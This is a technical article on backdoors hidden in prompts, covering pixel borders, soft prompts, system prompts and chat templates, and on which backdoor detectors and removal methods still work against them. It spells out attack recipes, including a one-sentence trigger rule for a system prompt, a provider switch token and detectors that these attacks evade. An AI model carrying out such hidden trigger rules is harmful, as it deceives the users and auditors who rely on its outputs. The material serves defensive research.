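# Testing backdoor defences against attacks hidden in prompts

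## What a prompt backdoor is and what a defender can see

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning system. The system answers ordinary inputs as usual, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. The attacker usually plants the rule in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by slipping doctored examples into the training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) puts most backdoor attacks on language models in this group.

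Other attacks leave the weights unchanged. Developers now often adapt a large model to a task by adding a prompt to its input, and an attacker who supplies the prompt can store the rule there. This prompt backdoor poses a different problem for defenders, because whoever runs the model can swap the prompt at any moment and the people at risk often never see it.

### The rule in the weights and the rule in the prompt

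In the standard image example, the backdoor rule is stored in the network's weights. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs. They took some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, and relabelled the stop signs among them as speed-limit signs. The network classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly, against 90.0% for one trained on unaltered data, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

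A buyer who tests such a network on a private set of photographs sees nothing wrong, because none of them contains the sticker. But the weights hold a trace of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present, so a defender who examines the network at least has something to look for.

Prompts came into use because retraining all the weights of a large model for each new task means storing a complete copy of the model per task. Prompt methods instead freeze the large model, called the backbone, and train only a small addition to its input, which can take several forms.

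A visual prompt can be made of pixels. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels and added a learned pattern to a border 30 pixels wide. The pattern need not look like anything recognisable to a person. With three colour channels, the border holds 69,840 adjustable numbers. If *x* is the image, *v* the pattern and *f* the backbone, the system computes *f*(*x* + *v*) instead of *f*(*x*), with the same *v* for every image. Training changes only *v*. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the learned border raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 54.2% to 78.2%.

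**Visual prompts made of vectors.** A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) added learned vectors that correspond to no part of the image to the sequence of patch vectors. Fifty of these vectors, with 768 numbers each, equal about 0.04% of the parameters in an 86-million-parameter backbone. A variant that inserts new vectors at every layer needs 0.53%.

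**Soft prompts.** The same idea works for language models, which also turn their input into vectors. A soft prompt is a short run of learned vectors placed before those of the user's text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) report that a five-vector prompt for a model with 11 billion parameters contains 20,480 numbers. They also looked up the real words closest to the learned vectors. When training started from the names of the answer classes, those names tended to remain among the closest words. They could not otherwise interpret the prompts.

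**System prompts.** A system prompt is a set of instructions that a deployer places before the user's text and keeps across conversations. The addition here is in ordinary language, so anyone who has the prompt can read it, but users usually do not have it.

Any of these can hold a backdoor. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, stored one in the colour values of a pixel border. They tested it on a public ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With an honest prompt, the model assigned 9.33% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, about what chance would give. With the poisoned prompt, it assigned 99.94% to that class, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 54.99% to 54.75%. Both runs used the same backbone, so the backdoor was in the prompt.

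A backdoor rule in a system prompt can be a single sentence. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this template: "If the sentence contains [trigger word], classify the sentence as [target label]." When GPT-4 was given this instruction and asked to classify sentences as positive or negative, it stayed at 96% accuracy on clean sentences and gave the attacker's label to every sentence with the trigger word. Other versions of the attack were triggered by sentences that open with a subordinate clause, or by any sentence on a chosen topic. With a topic trigger, the attacker does not have to alter the input at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that in practice an attacker would hide the instruction in a longer, innocent-looking text.

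A defender who examines only the backbone will find no backdoor. The backbone's weights are identical to the published ones, so comparing it with a trusted copy will show no differences, and none of its neurons have been trained to respond to the trigger. The defender has to examine either the prompt or the backbone and prompt running together, which Huang and colleagues call the prompted model.

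An attacker can also poison the backbone instead of the prompt. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this so that the backdoor appears once the victim trains a prompt for the backbone. The weights are then the right place to look, although the six defences they tried mostly failed. They also note that a prompt backdoor is tied to one prompt and stops working if the victim picks another. How much this protects the victim depends on whether they can choose the prompt.

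### Who holds the prompt

The defender's situation is most favourable when the user downloads the prompt. Huang and colleagues imagine a firm that trains prompts to order. The customer sends in labelled images, gets a prompt back and runs it with a public backbone. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) add public repositories as a second route. They study medical image models with learned vectors placed before the class names, on the text side of the model. Their defender has the backbone, the suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images, but cannot retrain the backbone. The attacker also cannot change a downloaded prompt or withdraw it when an inspection starts.

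A user who has the file may still be unable to judge it. Huang and colleagues argue that a user with the means to train many comparison prompts for a detector would not have needed the prompt-making service. People also overlook parts of what they download. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, hid a rule in the chat template, a small program in the model file that puts a conversation into the form the model expects. Fewer than ten added lines inserted a secret instruction whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack left the weights untouched, and the automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not catch the altered files. Third parties routinely repackage models on that site, and although users could open the template and read it, few have a reason to.

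The user can see even less when the model is available only through a provider's service, as in *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The user uploads training images and possibly the backbone. The provider trains the prompt vectors, hosts the whole system and gives the user an interface that takes images and returns answers. Even a user who has an exact copy of the backbone therefore cannot inspect the vectors the provider adds to it. In backdoor mode, the provider adds one extra learned vector, the switch token, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer for images with the trigger. In clean mode, the provider leaves out the switch token, and the model classifies even those images correctly.

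Some published tests let the user do more than this setting allows. When Yang and colleagues tested methods for removing the backdoor, they let the user retrain the prompt vectors, which an ordinary customer of a hosted service cannot do.

Users of commercial chatbots are in much the same position, because companies rarely disclose system prompts, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *AISPA*. They accept that this secrecy is partly legitimate, since it protects design work and makes some attacks harder. They audited 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products and found that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against the user, such as an instruction never to admit to being an AI. These instructions are not backdoors, but they show that users cannot assume a hidden prompt serves their interests. Users also cannot simply cancel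 the prompt with a message of their own, because the model developer's instructions usually take priority, followed by the deployer's and then the user's (*Position is Power*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before deployment. This would let someone on the user's side read the submitted prompt, but a deployer who can edit the prompt could still do so after the review.

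When a platform hosts prompts written by third parties, the user and the platform's operator are both potential defenders, but they can see different things. The main example is OpenAI's custom versions of ChatGPT, where people write instructions for a special purpose and others use the result without seeing those instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of over 3 million such versions and assume an attacker who controls only the instructions. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes the same arrangement and likewise objects that outsiders can hardly inspect the instructions. The user of a custom version can see no more than the customer of a hosted service, while the operator holds the full text and runs the model. OpenAI reviews custom versions before they spread, but Zhang and colleagues describe that review as aimed at fraudulent, hateful or explicit content, and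 a rule that applies only when one odd word appears need not look like any of these.

| Who is defending | Can read | Can change | Can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who downloaded the prompt | The prompt, the backbone's weights and its internal activity | The prompt: edit it, retrain it or throw it away | Without limit |
| Customer of a provider's service | Answers, sometimes with confidence scores | Only the inputs | Whatever the service accepts, in whichever mode the provider has set |
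| User of a custom version on a platform | Answers | Only their own messages, which rank below the hidden instructions | As much as the platform allows |
| Operator of the platform | The full written instructions | The instructions: edit or remove them | Without limit |

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Suppose someone tests a ten-class image classifier on 100 clean images and 100 triggered images, none of them from the attacker's chosen class. The classifier gets 92 of the clean images right, so its benign accuracy is 92%. It puts 97 of the triggered images in the attacker's class, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 97%.

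Benign accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of a clean prompt on the same task. Huang and colleagues' poisoned prompt reached 55%, and their clean prompt did no better. The ASR also needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor will still misclassify some triggered images into the attacker's class. That baseline is near 10% with ten classes, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 50% for a task with two possible answers.

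A detector placed in front of the classifier gives each image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. If it flags 80 of 100 triggered images and 5 of 100 clean ones, its false acceptance rate (the share of triggered images that get through) is 20%, and its false rejection rate (the share of clean images it stops) is 5%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 95 triggered and 30 clean images, which changes the rates to 5% and 30%. Because moving the threshold can improve one rate while worsening the other, a paper that reports only one gives readers little information about how well the detector works.

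AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Every triggered image is paired with every clean one, which makes 10,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the triggered image has the higher suspicion score. If that happens in 9,400 pairs, the AUROC is 0.94. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Yang and colleagues add a measure called ASR-D, the attack success rate after a detector has filtered the inputs. A high ASR-D means the attack still works with the detector in place.

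Some detectors classify whole prompts rather than images, so their AUROC compares poisoned prompts with clean ones. The samples can then be very small. Huang and colleagues tested one well-known detector on five prompts of each kind, which makes 25 pairs, so ranking a single pair differently can change the AUROC by 0.04.

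## What existing defences need and whether a prompt attack supplies it

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for someone who has received a trained network and suspects its weights. A prompt attack leaves the weights clean, but many of these defences still apply because they work by feeding inputs to the model and examining its outputs, without inspecting the weights. They can therefore treat a backbone with a prompt attached like any other model. Huang and colleagues applied existing defences to this combination.

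Whether a method can be used against prompt attacks therefore depends on what it has to read or change. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares seven detectors on this point ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor). Some check a training set, some a finished model and some a single input. A prompt attack completely rules out only those that check a training set.

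### Cleaning the training data

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that examines the training data. The defender passes every training example through the network, records the activations of a late layer, and sorts those for each class into two clusters. In the attacker's chosen class, the genuine images and the relabelled images with the trigger tend to land in different clusters, because the network uses different features to give them the same label. The defender can then delete the suspicious cluster and retrain.

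All of this requires the doctored training set. Huang and colleagues point out that the attacker in their setting sends the victim a prompt and no data. The customer of a prompt-making service does have the training images they uploaded, but those are clean. The provider adds the trigger to some of them after the upload, so clustering the customer's copy would find no doctored images. If the backdoor is written as an instruction, there may be no training set at all.

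### Testing the whole model

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, detects a backdoor by looking for the shortcut it gives the classifier. Making a clean digit classifier call every picture a 7 requires altering a good deal of each picture. But if an attacker has trained the classifier to answer 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner, altering those few pixels is enough. The defender therefore measures, for each class, the smallest change that forces all images into that class, and checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

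The change consists of a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it, and the pattern supplies the new colours:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a candidate class *t*, an optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term is an error measure that is small when the classifier puts the altered images in class *t*. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which penalises large changes. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the change still works on more than 99% of the images. Running the search once per class yields a list of mask sizes, *L*. The anomaly index of class *k* is its distance from the median size, divided by the typical distance:

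index(*k*) = |*L*ₖ − median(*L*)| / (1.4826 × median(|*L* − median(*L*)|))

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal curve. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when a class's size is below the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 20, 85, 88, 91, 95, 97, 99, 102, 105 and 110. The median is 96 and the median distance from it is 7, so the denominator is about 10.4. Only the class with size 20 is suspicious, because its index is 76 / 10.4, or 7.3, while the next smallest gets 1.1.

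The threshold of 2 is not very strict. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, a clean class has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, so in a clean model with ten classes, at least one would do so about a fifth of the time. With only two classes, the index can't reach the threshold. Both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so both classes get an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the masks is. Xu and colleagues accordingly list Neural Cleanse as unable to handle two-class models. This matters for prompts because many text tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, have just two answers.

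The optimiser needs gradients, which show how the output would shift if each pixel or mask value changed slightly. Computing them requires the model's weights. A user who has downloaded both the backbone and the prompt can run the method unchanged except for replacing *f*(*x*′) with *f*(*x*′ + *v*), where *v* is the prompt. The alteration should be applied to the user's image before the prompt is added, because a search that could also overwrite the prompt would be testing a different system. The customer of a hosted service cannot compute the gradients and would need a related method that uses only queries. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, mention two, B3D and AEVA, but describe B3D as mainly effective against patch triggers and warn that AEVA may struggle with larger triggers. These limits matter here because the trigger in Yang and colleagues' switch-token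 attack is faint noise spread across the whole image.

Another difficulty is that words, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually, so text has no direct equivalent of sliding a mask value from 0 to 1. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two later methods, PICCOLO and DBS, get round this by optimising the probability that each word in the vocabulary belongs to the trigger. A user with the weights could in principle run such a search on a backbone with a soft prompt attached.

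MNTD, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the search for a trigger. The defender instead trains a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to recognise backdoored models from examples. It takes three steps:

1. The defender trains a large number of "shadow models" for the same task. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean ones and 2,048 with backdoors, using a clean dataset 2% the size of the full training set. They drew the triggers at random, varying shape, position, colour, transparency, target class and the share of doctored examples, so that the meta-classifier would not learn to recognise just one attack.
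2. The defender sends the same ten query images to every shadow model. For a task with ten classes, each model returns 100 confidence scores, and these are the only description of it that the meta-classifier receives.
3. The defender trains the meta-classifier and adjusts the queries at the same time. The queries start as random noise and gradually become images on which clean and backdoored models answer differently.

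Inspecting a suspect model then takes ten queries. None of them has to contain the attacker's trigger, because the method relies on a backdoor also slightly changing the model's answers to other inputs.

If applied literally, MNTD would require the defender to train thousands of whole models. When the backbone is fixed and clean, it makes more sense to keep one backbone and train shadow prompts for it. Huang and colleagues did this with 340 clean and 340 backdoored prompts, varying the size and position of the trigger and the share of doctored images. They also built a detector that places the prompt on a black image and passes the result to a small image classifier with four convolutional layers, trained to separate clean prompts from backdoored ones. This detector requires the prompt file, whereas MNTD needs only the prompted model's outputs.

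A customer of a hosted service could therefore run MNTD in principle, if the service returns confidence scores. Preparing the test is difficult because the shadow prompts have to resemble the provider's prompt, so the customer needs a copy of the backbone and must guess how many vectors the provider adds and where. The finished queries began as noise and may not look like anything a real customer would upload, so a provider watching for inspections could recognise them and answer in clean mode.

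### Testing each input

Input-level methods run while the model is in use, testing whether its answer to each image or sentence depends on the content in the normal way. Most of these tests rely on the trigger being strong enough to decide the answer whatever else is in the image. If it is, the answer should stay the same when the image is damaged in ways that would change the classification of an ordinary image.

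Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, do the damage by overlaying other pictures. They make *N* copies of the incoming image, usually 100, and blend each with a different clean image. In their illustration, a clean handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 receives varying labels. After they add a small square that serves as the trigger for "7", the same 8 is classified as 7 in every blend. To turn this into a score, they compute the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is, and take the average:

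H = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ

Here *y*ₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for copy *n*. With ten classes, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to about 3.32, when it finds all ten equally likely. A low average suggests a trigger. (An appendix by Huang and colleagues gives the rule the other way round, flagging high entropy. This is evidently a slip, since their main text says that predictions on triggered inputs are the more stable ones.)

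Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how much the predicted class varies between copies, but the formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each copy. The two tend to go together, because a picture made of two digits is hard to classify. But if a model gave each copy a different label with full confidence, the entropy would be 0, and the input would look as if it had a trigger. The formula also requires confidence scores, so a customer who gets only labels can't use STRIP as written. They could instead compute the entropy of how often each label appears, but that is a different score and needs its own threshold.

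The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. They compute H for a batch of these images, fit a normal curve to the values and pick the false rejection rate they can tolerate. For one classifier of small photographs, the entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false rejection rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28.

STRIP can be applied to a prompted model without modification. The user blends the images, and a hosted service then adds the prompt automatically, so the user doesn't need a copy of the model or the prompt. The provider must keep the system in the same mode for the original image and all its blended copies. STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any image. Gao and colleagues place triggers that work only on certain classes outside the method's scope, because blending in another picture can disable them.

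To apply the same idea to text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, because the trigger will usually survive. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) generalises the procedure by matching the type of perturbation to the type of input. The test is well suited to a written rule triggered by one odd word, but less suited to one triggered by topic, because replacing enough words eventually changes the topic.

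*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) searches for the trigger's location. It first uses Grad-CAM to find the part of the image that contributes most to the predicted class. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score, then adds the maps up into a coarse heat map. SentiNet keeps the areas above 15% of the heat map's maximum and cuts away those that also support other plausible classes. This can remove a face, for example, while keeping a sticker on it.

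Next, Chou and colleagues paste the remaining region onto clean images and count how many switch to the suspect class. A trigger should switch most of them. A small ordinary object should not, but a large one may cover so much of the picture that the classifier gets it wrong anyway. To separate these cases, they fill the same region with noise and measure the model's average confidence. If confidence stays high with the noise but the original content changes the label, the content is responsible. They plot both measurements for a set of clean images, draw a boundary around the points, and flag inputs that fall outside it.

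Chou and colleagues also intended SentiNet for networks that nobody has tampered with, because a specially designed sticker can fool those too. The method therefore doesn't require tampered weights, and a user with the backbone and prompt can apply it to the two together. However, the trigger must be small and compact. When noise covers the whole image, there is no single region for the heat map to highlight, so the method is poorly suited to Yang and colleagues' attack even when the user has every file. Customers of a hosted service cannot run it at all, because Grad-CAM needs gradients and internal activity.

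Two more recent image detectors need only the predicted labels. Scale-Up makes the image brighter. The defender multiplies all pixel values by a series of factors, cuts off anything above the maximum, and records the share of copies that keep the original label:

score(*x*) = share of factors *k* for which *f*(*k* · *x*) = *f*(*x*)

Yang and colleagues used factors from 1 to 11. An ordinary image soon loses its detail and changes class, while an image with a trigger tends to stay in the attacker's class. A high score therefore suggests a trigger.

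TeCo uses ordinary kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, fog, frost, contrast changes and heavy compression; Yang and colleagues' version has 13 of them. For each kind, the defender increases the strength until the label changes and records that strength. A clean image's label tends to change at similar strengths across all kinds of damage. A trigger may survive fog but not blur, so TeCo treats a large spread in these strengths as a warning sign. Scale-Up treats an easily changed label as a sign that the image is clean, whereas TeCo flags the image if its label changes easily under some kinds of damage but not others.

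Both defences can run on a downloaded or a served model. When the user applies Scale-Up to a model with a pixel prompt, the image gets brighter but the prompt keeps its original strength, so the balance between them shifts with each brightening factor. A threshold taken from experiments on networks without a prompt may therefore not fit, and the user should set a new one on clean images.

These detectors also assume an active backdoor. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that on a clean model Scale-Up and TeCo could not tell images with a trigger from images without one, and would wrongly reject many ordinary inputs. They recommend testing the whole model first and filtering inputs only if it has a backdoor. This is sensible advice for a downloaded prompt, but on a served model the result of the first test may no longer hold when the next image arrives.

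For text, ONION removes words that don't belong. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text with *n* words is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(word *i* | earlier words))

ONION computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the full sentence and the perplexity *p*ᵢ of the sentence without word *i*. If *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ is large, the sentence reads much more naturally without that word, and ONION deletes it. For example, removing the meaningless "cf" from "the film was cf wonderful" would greatly reduce the perplexity.

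*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) notes that ONION needs no access to the attacked model. It uses a separate language model to score only the input, so it makes no difference whether the backdoor is in the weights, a soft prompt or a system prompt. Users of a commercial chatbot could run it on their own messages before sending them. But ONION works by deleting odd words, and the subordinate-clause and topic triggers of Zhang, Li and colleagues contain none.

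Someone who can read a system prompt could also run ONION on it. If a rule's trigger is a nonsense word, that word has to appear in the prompt, where it might stand out from the surrounding English. But product codes and unusual names in a harmless prompt would stand out too, and a rule with a topic trigger is fluent throughout. ONION can't be used on a soft prompt because it has no words to score.

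### Removing a backdoor

Removal methods require more than detectors do, because the defender must change the model as well as query it. In an ordinary network, the defender changes the weights. With a prompt backdoor, the backbone's weights have nothing wrong with them. Changing them also gives up the storage saving that prompts were meant to bring, as Wei and colleagues argue about removal methods in general. The natural adaptation is to leave the backbone frozen and repair the prompt.

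Fine-Pruning assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons by average activity, and gradually switches off the least active ones. Training on clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy. A clean backbone has no neurons that an attacker trained to respond to the trigger, so the original reason for pruning no longer applies. Pruning could still interfere with the attack if the prompt makes triggered inputs activate neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, but this isn't guaranteed.

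Huang and colleagues therefore pruned the prompt instead, removing the pixels with the smallest absolute values first. The original method ranks neurons by how they behave on clean data, but prompt pixels are constants, so they cannot be ranked this way. There is no obvious reason why the backdoor should sit in the pixels with small values. Removing every pixel removes the backdoor, but also everything the prompt had learned about the task.

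Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, uses a teacher and a student. The defender copies the suspect network and trains the copy briefly on clean data, which weakens the backdoor somewhat. This copy is the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on clean data with two aims: to classify correctly, and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image the activity of a layer is concentrated. In outline, the student minimises

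classification error + β · (distance between the student's and the teacher's attention maps)

where β sets the weight of the second aim. In a prompted model the defender can train only the prompt. Yang and colleagues accordingly compared a single layer, the attention layer directly after the point where the prompt enters. The adaptation inherits a risk from the original. The teacher starts out with the same backdoor, and if the brief training leaves the backdoor intact, the student has nothing better to imitate.

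I-BAU treats removal as a contest between two optimisers. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, trace this way of setting up the problem to it. The inner optimiser looks for a single small change δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image. The outer one adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the correct labels despite that change:

min over θ of max over δ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ)

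The change δ stands in for the unknown trigger. The best δ depends on the weights θ, and I-BAU accounts for this when it calculates how to adjust them. For a prompt backdoor, the defender replaces θ with the numbers in the prompt and keeps the rest of the procedure. I-BAU needs the least change of the three removal methods because its formula does not depend on which numbers the outer optimiser adjusts.

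NAD, I-BAU and prompt pruning all require the prompt file and clean images. NAD and I-BAU retrain the prompt, so they also need gradients. A customer of a hosted service therefore cannot use any of the three. Even if the provider allowed retraining, it would not change a switch token that the provider had set aside. With written instructions there is nothing to optimise, so the corresponding repair is for the platform's operator to find and delete the offending sentence.

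The owner of a downloaded prompt can always take the cruder option of discarding it. Wang and colleagues explain that the owner of a backdoored network may prefer to repair it because other suppliers can be hard to find and retraining is impossible without the original data. Discarding a prompt is a much smaller loss, since the model, the expensive part of the system, is clean and can be kept.

### Defences built for a poisoned backbone

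Several defences mention prompts in their titles or descriptions but address the reverse problem, in which the user's prompt is clean and the attacker has already compromised the backbone.

Wei and colleagues consider a user who downloads a poisoned language model and trains a soft prompt for it. The attacker does not know the user's task, so cannot target a particular label. Instead, the attacker trains the backbone to produce one fixed internal output vector whenever the trigger appears, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The user's system then gives every triggered input whichever label it assigns to that vector.

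LMSanitator looks for these fixed vectors without trying to reconstruct the trigger words. The defender inserts trainable vectors at a random point in clean sentences and optimises them for two effects that a trigger has and ordinary words lack: moving the backbone's output far from its usual value, and making the outputs for different sentences nearly identical. After discarding false finds, the defender keeps the remaining output vectors as fingerprints. When the system is in use, a monitor compares each new output with the fingerprints, looking only at whether each number is positive or negative. If at least about 80% of the signs match (614 out of 768 in a typical smaller model), the monitor reports a trigger, and a sliding window then deletes words from the input until the match disappears.

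This search should find nothing when run on the backbone in a prompt attack, because no fixed vector was trained into the weights. A clean result would be correct but would give no information about the prompt. Wei and colleagues know of attacks that put the backdoor in a soft prompt, but consider them a poor fit for how people use prompt tuning. They argue that users can easily train a prompt themselves, so they have little reason to download one from an attacker. This is a reasonable objection to attacks on people with their own data and hardware. It is weaker for hosted services, whose customers would rather not do the training, and it does not apply to custom chatbots, which are meant to be used with somebody else's prompt.

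PromptFix also starts from a backdoored language model, and uses a prompt as the remedy. The model stays frozen. The defender learns two sets of soft tokens, a stand-in trigger *t* and a fixing prompt *p*, by solving

min over *p* of [ *w* · ℓ(*f*(*p*, *x*), *y*) − min over *t* of ℓ(*f*(*p*, *t*, *x*), *y*′) ]

*y* is the correct label, *y*′ is the attacker's label and *w* balances the two parts. The inner step finds the tokens that are best at producing the attacker's label. The outer step changes the fixing prompt so that even these tokens no longer produce that label, while ordinary inputs keep their correct labels. A further term keeps the model's internal representation of clean text close to what it was without the fixing prompt. Zhang, Xi and colleagues emphasise that the stand-in trigger never has to be turned back into real words, so the defender avoids the hardest part of searching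 for triggers in text.

PromptFix is easier than LMSanitator to apply to a prompt backdoor. Its formula treats *f* as a fixed function, and a clean backbone with a poisoned soft prompt in front fits that description. A user with both the backbone and the prompt could learn a second prompt that cancels the backdoor in the first. It would be simpler, though, to retrain the first prompt or discard it.

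*Prompting the Unseen* uses visual prompts to detect backdoors in image classifiers. Its method, BPROM, learns a prompt that adapts a suspect classifier to an unrelated task, and treats poor accuracy on that task as a sign of a backdoor. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that in a backdoored classifier the attacker's class borders on all the others, which makes the classifier harder to adapt. BPROM learns the prompt for the suspect model from queries alone, so a customer could try it on a whole hosted system, including any hidden prompt. However, its rationale concerns classifiers trained on doctored data, which does not describe a clean backbone with a poisoned prompt.

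The table shows what each method needs and who could use it against a prompt backdoor. In the last column, "yes" means that the customer can run the method, but its results still depend on the mode the provider has set at that moment.

| Method | Signal | Access needed | Downloaded prompt | Served model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | A class in the training data that splits into two groups | The doctored training set | No | No |
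| Neural Cleanse | One class that needs a far smaller change than the rest | Gradients, clean images | Yes, with more than two classes | No, though query-only relatives exist |
| MNTD | Answers to learned queries that resemble those of backdoored examples | Confidence scores, many example models | Yes, with example prompts in place of models | Only with a copy of the backbone and a good guess at the prompt's form |
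| STRIP | Confident answers despite overlaid images or replaced words | Confidence scores, clean inputs | Yes | Yes, if the service returns scores |
| SentiNet | A small region that carries its label to other images | Gradients, internal activity, clean images | Yes, for compact triggers | No |
| Scale-Up | A label that survives brightening | Labels | Yes | Yes |
| TeCo | Uneven resistance to different kinds of damage | Labels | Yes | Yes |
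| ONION | Words whose removal lowers perplexity | The input text, a separate language model | Yes, for odd-word triggers | Yes, for odd-word triggers |
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs | Permission to change the weights, clean inputs | Only by pruning the prompt, with a different signal | No |
| NAD | Attention that differs from a retrained teacher's | Permission to change the weights, clean images | Yes, by retraining the prompt | No |
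| I-BAU | One shared change that causes the most errors | Permission to change the weights, clean images | Yes, by retraining the prompt | No |
| LMSanitator | A fixed output vector that a trigger produces | The backbone's weights, clean sentences | No, it checks the backbone | No |
| PromptFix | Soft tokens that force the attacker's label | Gradients, a few labelled examples | In principle, with a second prompt | No |

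## Tests on image prompts whose backdoor is always active

Huang and colleagues tested several of these defences against BadVisualPrompt, their own attack on pixel-border prompts. The customer keeps the downloaded prompt, so the backdoor stays active throughout every test.

### The attack

The provider takes the customer's training images, adds the trigger to 5% of them and relabels those as the target class *t*. It then trains the border *v* to minimise

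average of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *v*), *y*) over clean images + λ · average of ℓ(*f*(*x*′ + *v*), *t*) over triggered images

where *x*′ is an image with the trigger and λ sets how much the attack counts relative to ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. Their trigger was a small patch of alternating black and white pixels in the bottom right corner, one sixteenth as wide as the picture. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is 2 × 2 pixels.

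The tests used three datasets of ten classes each: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and EuroSAT (satellite pictures of land). The four backbones were ResNet-50, BiT-M (a ResNet-50 trained on more images), a larger network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, and CLIP. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.5% in all twelve combinations. Benign accuracy fell by more than 1.2 points only for the Instagram network on SVHN, from 72.02% to 68.80%. A version of the attack with three trigger positions, each leading to a different class, did a little worse, with ASRs between 78.47% and 99.96%.

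Unlike most backdoors, this one depends on where the trigger is. Huang and colleagues moved a 4 × 4 trigger from near the border towards the middle of the picture, which the system enlarges sevenfold before adding the border. The ASR fell from 84.08% at 26 pixels from the border to 17.76% at 54 pixels. A trigger in the centre worked well only on CLIP, so an attacker who wants to use the centre on other backbones has to design a better trigger. This also mattered for detection.

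### Inspecting the model or the prompt

Neural Cleanse did poorly when Huang and colleagues tested it on five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 prompts. At the usual anomaly index threshold of 2, it missed too many poisoned prompts on ResNet-50, BiT-M and the Instagram network, and flagged too many clean ones on CLIP. About half the time, its verdict did not match the trigger it reconstructed. In one case, it placed the trigger in the correct corner but gave an index of 1.82, which counts as clean. In another, the index was 3.73, but the reconstructed pattern was in the wrong place. Even a correct detection may therefore have been luck.

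Five prompts of each kind are enough to show that the method is unreliable, but too few to estimate how often it fails. A detector that caught all five could still have a true detection rate as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

Later tests also gave negative results. In *BadPromptFL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied federated prompt learning, where many participants train a shared prompt on their own data and a server averages their versions. Malicious participants planted a backdoor in CLIP's text-side prompt. Neural Cleanse gave the four resulting models indices between 1.075 and 1.712, all below the threshold. The trigger was faint noise over the whole picture, which suits Neural Cleanse poorly because the method looks for a small patch. Yang and colleagues did use a patch in *BadBone*, where the attacker poisons the backbone, but the six indices were still only 1.03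 to 1.45.

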